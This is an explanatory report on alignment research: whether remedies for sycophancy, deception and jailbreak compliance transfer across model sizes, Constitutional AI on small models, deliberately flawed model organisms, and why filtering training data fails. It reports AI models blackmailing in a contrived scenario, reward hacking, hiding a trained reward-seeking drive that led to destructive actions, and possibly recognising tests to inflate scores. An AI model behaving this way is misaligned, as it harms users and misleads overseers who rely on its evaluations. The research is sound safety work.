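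In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether training methods transfer. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each attempt, the agents could train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

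Like Domingues and colleagues, the researchers measured change as a share of the gap between the starting score and the maximum, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale ending at 1 closes 75% of the gap. They combined the shares from several tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

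The researchers then trained a larger model with each chosen method and gave it a test that the agents had never seen. The trained models did better than the untrained baseline on all ten failures. Training also generally reduced the failures in longer conversations with an AI auditor, which is stronger evidence because the researchers hadn't used those conversations to choose the methods.

The larger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters as the originals, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner call them much larger. The biggest step, from a Llama model of 3 billion parameters to a Phi model of 14 billion, was just over two doublings, and reaching DeepSeek-V3.1's 671 billion would take more than five further doublings. The test therefore covered only sizes at which insecure code had little effect on most models, whereas it clearly misaligned the larger DeepSeek. A remedy that works at the tested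 sizes may still fail if the problem becomes severe only in larger models.

In four of the ten tests, the larger model came from a different family. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of size, but suggests that the methods aren't tied to one family.

The researchers also ran the search directly on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures at the same time. These runs show that agents can find remedies for a large model, but not that remedies found on a small model will work on a large one. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the released model.

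The remedies probably made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten of the main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be chance, so the methods passed the researchers' check for lost abilities. But drops in all ten runs are unlikely to be chance, even though some runs shared a starting model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check could rule out a collapse in ability but couldn't show that ability was unchanged.

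### Constitutional AI on a smaller model

Findings can also fail to transfer from a larger model to a smaller one. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI in 2022 on a model of about 52 billion parameters. The model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. In a second stage, an AI judge picks the less harmful of two answers, and the model trains on these preferences.

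Zhang (2025) tried a version of this on Llama 3 8B in *Constitution or Collapse?*. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, so the main benefit carried over. Helpfulness fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 on a ten-point scale. Most of that loss came in the second answer of each conversation, where the score dropped by one point, compared with about 0.2 points in the first.

The model also sometimes ended an answer by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to the model's own revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. Training on these revisions seems to have taught the model to repeat whole sentences.

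Zhang's experiment included only one model size, so it can't establish the paper's conclusion that models can improve from their own output only at scale. It also differed from Anthropic's in the base model, the judge and the method of preference training. A 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same emojis might also have learned to repeat itself. Anthropic's larger model may have written cleaner revisions, in which case the problem would lie more in the data than in the small model's ability to learn from it.

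*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a follow-up project by Zhang, used GPT-4o-mini to remove repeated sentences and emojis before each stage. Training ran smoothly, and the share of answer pairs in which the model favoured the less harmful answer rose from 32% to 68%. But Zhang hadn't yet run the planned tests of helpfulness, safety and repetition on the finished model. The remedy is promising but unproven, because smooth training doesn't show that the repetition has gone.

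### Models trained to misbehave

Many safety experiments use model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of flattery, to study the problem before it appears in a commercial system. But the training that creates the flaw can cause other damage, and a remedy or detector may then respond to that damage instead of the flaw.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports tests of several public collections of models. Most of the models kept their scores on a knowledge test but became worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. One Qwen model used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%.

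Some models also repeated material from their training documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 without being asked. References to PRISM-4 or its fictional maker appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 completions from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. In a sample of 300 of these references, 41% were unrelated to the prompt. One flattering model, asked what had inspired a book's author, answered that it was PRISM-4's social dynamics.

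Replies to the post dispute how serious the damage is. A developer of the Qwen models explained that the team had trained them without reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken format. The developer added that the team had based its main results on Llama models. Another reader pointed out that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow instructions less exactly. These objections seem fair, but they don't explain the leaked documents.

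The leaks matter most in auditing tests, where investigators try to find a model's hidden flaw. Another research team replied that similar leaks are common in public model organisms. On one collection of these models, an auditor using a tool that finds leaked text detected the flaws 73% of the time, more often than with any other tool tested. A model that developed a hidden goal during ordinary training would have no such documents to leak, so the same tool might find nothing.

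There is still a good case for using model organisms, because researchers know which flaw each one has and can check whether a detector or remedy works. Arcadia Alignment argues that an extreme example can be a demanding test of a remedy, while a more natural one is better for learning how a flaw arises. But the extreme example is demanding only if its side effects don't make the flaw easier to find or remove. Using many models made in different ways would reduce that risk, because a detector that relied on one method's side effects would fail on models made by other methods.

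### Why filtering training data often fails

Finding and removing the responsible examples can reduce a flaw that comes from fine-tuning data. Tülu 3 denied fewer true claims about inventions after Murray and colleagues removed some of the examples behind this error. But a team at Google DeepMind found that removing examples often fails for traits a model picks up from its teacher, the model that wrote its example answers.

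The team studied traits of Gemini 3 Flash, including blackmail in a contrived scenario and denial that the year is 2026. They trained the base model on 10,000 prompts from another developer's data, using answers from different teachers. Both traits appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and largely disappeared when the answers were the other developer's originals.

They then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to just these prompts removed most of the date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts involving role-play.

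When the team dropped the date prompts, nothing left in the data taught the model how to treat dates, and it seems to have learned this from Gemini's other answers, whereas the replacement answers taught it a different behaviour. Tice and colleagues saw something similar when training from scratch, where adding stories of well-behaved AIs worked much better than removing text about AI. Tülu 3's habit may have been easier to filter out because it came from one small group of examples, while a teacher's traits can leave traces in every answer it writes.

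Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data, could explain why filtering fails. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely because Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Draganov and colleagues weakened that argument by finding that traits can sometimes pass between different models. The DeepMind team doesn't yet know which features of the answers left after filtering carry the traits.

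### What the smaller tests leave out

A model can be too small to show an effect. Baines and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 50 million tokens of their documents, and its behaviour didn't change with any amount. A team with only that model would have concluded that the documents do nothing, and would have missed how easily conflicting examples override them in larger models.

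Later training can undo an experiment's result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't test whether their remedies survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. There is reason to doubt that they would, because most of the documents' effect on the Gemma 4 model disappeared after reinforcement learning. Even a remedy that works on models of every size could wear off if this kind of training follows it.

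Artificial data can make a method look more general than it is. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the later examples, and midtraining on documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%. But the documents included stories of dispatchers applying the two rules. When the researchers replaced these stories with general descriptions, the benefit shrank. Developers can't write a demonstration for every situation a commercial model will face, so the result with descriptions alone is more relevant.

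A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI warns that documents about AI safety could teach a model to recognise tests, which would raise its scores without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that increased signs of test awareness in larger models, but their main check on small models covered only lost abilities. A remedy chosen on small models could therefore teach a larger one to recognise tests without anyone noticing.

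Finally, some failures require abilities or tools that a weaker model lacks. In the DeepMind team's blackmail scenario, the other developer's model, Olmo 3, almost never noticed the opportunity, so the absence of blackmail is weak evidence about its values. Tools can also reveal behaviour that doesn't appear in conversation. Baines and colleagues cite an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a version of Claude Opus to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get reward, but looked the same as the comparison model in chat tests.
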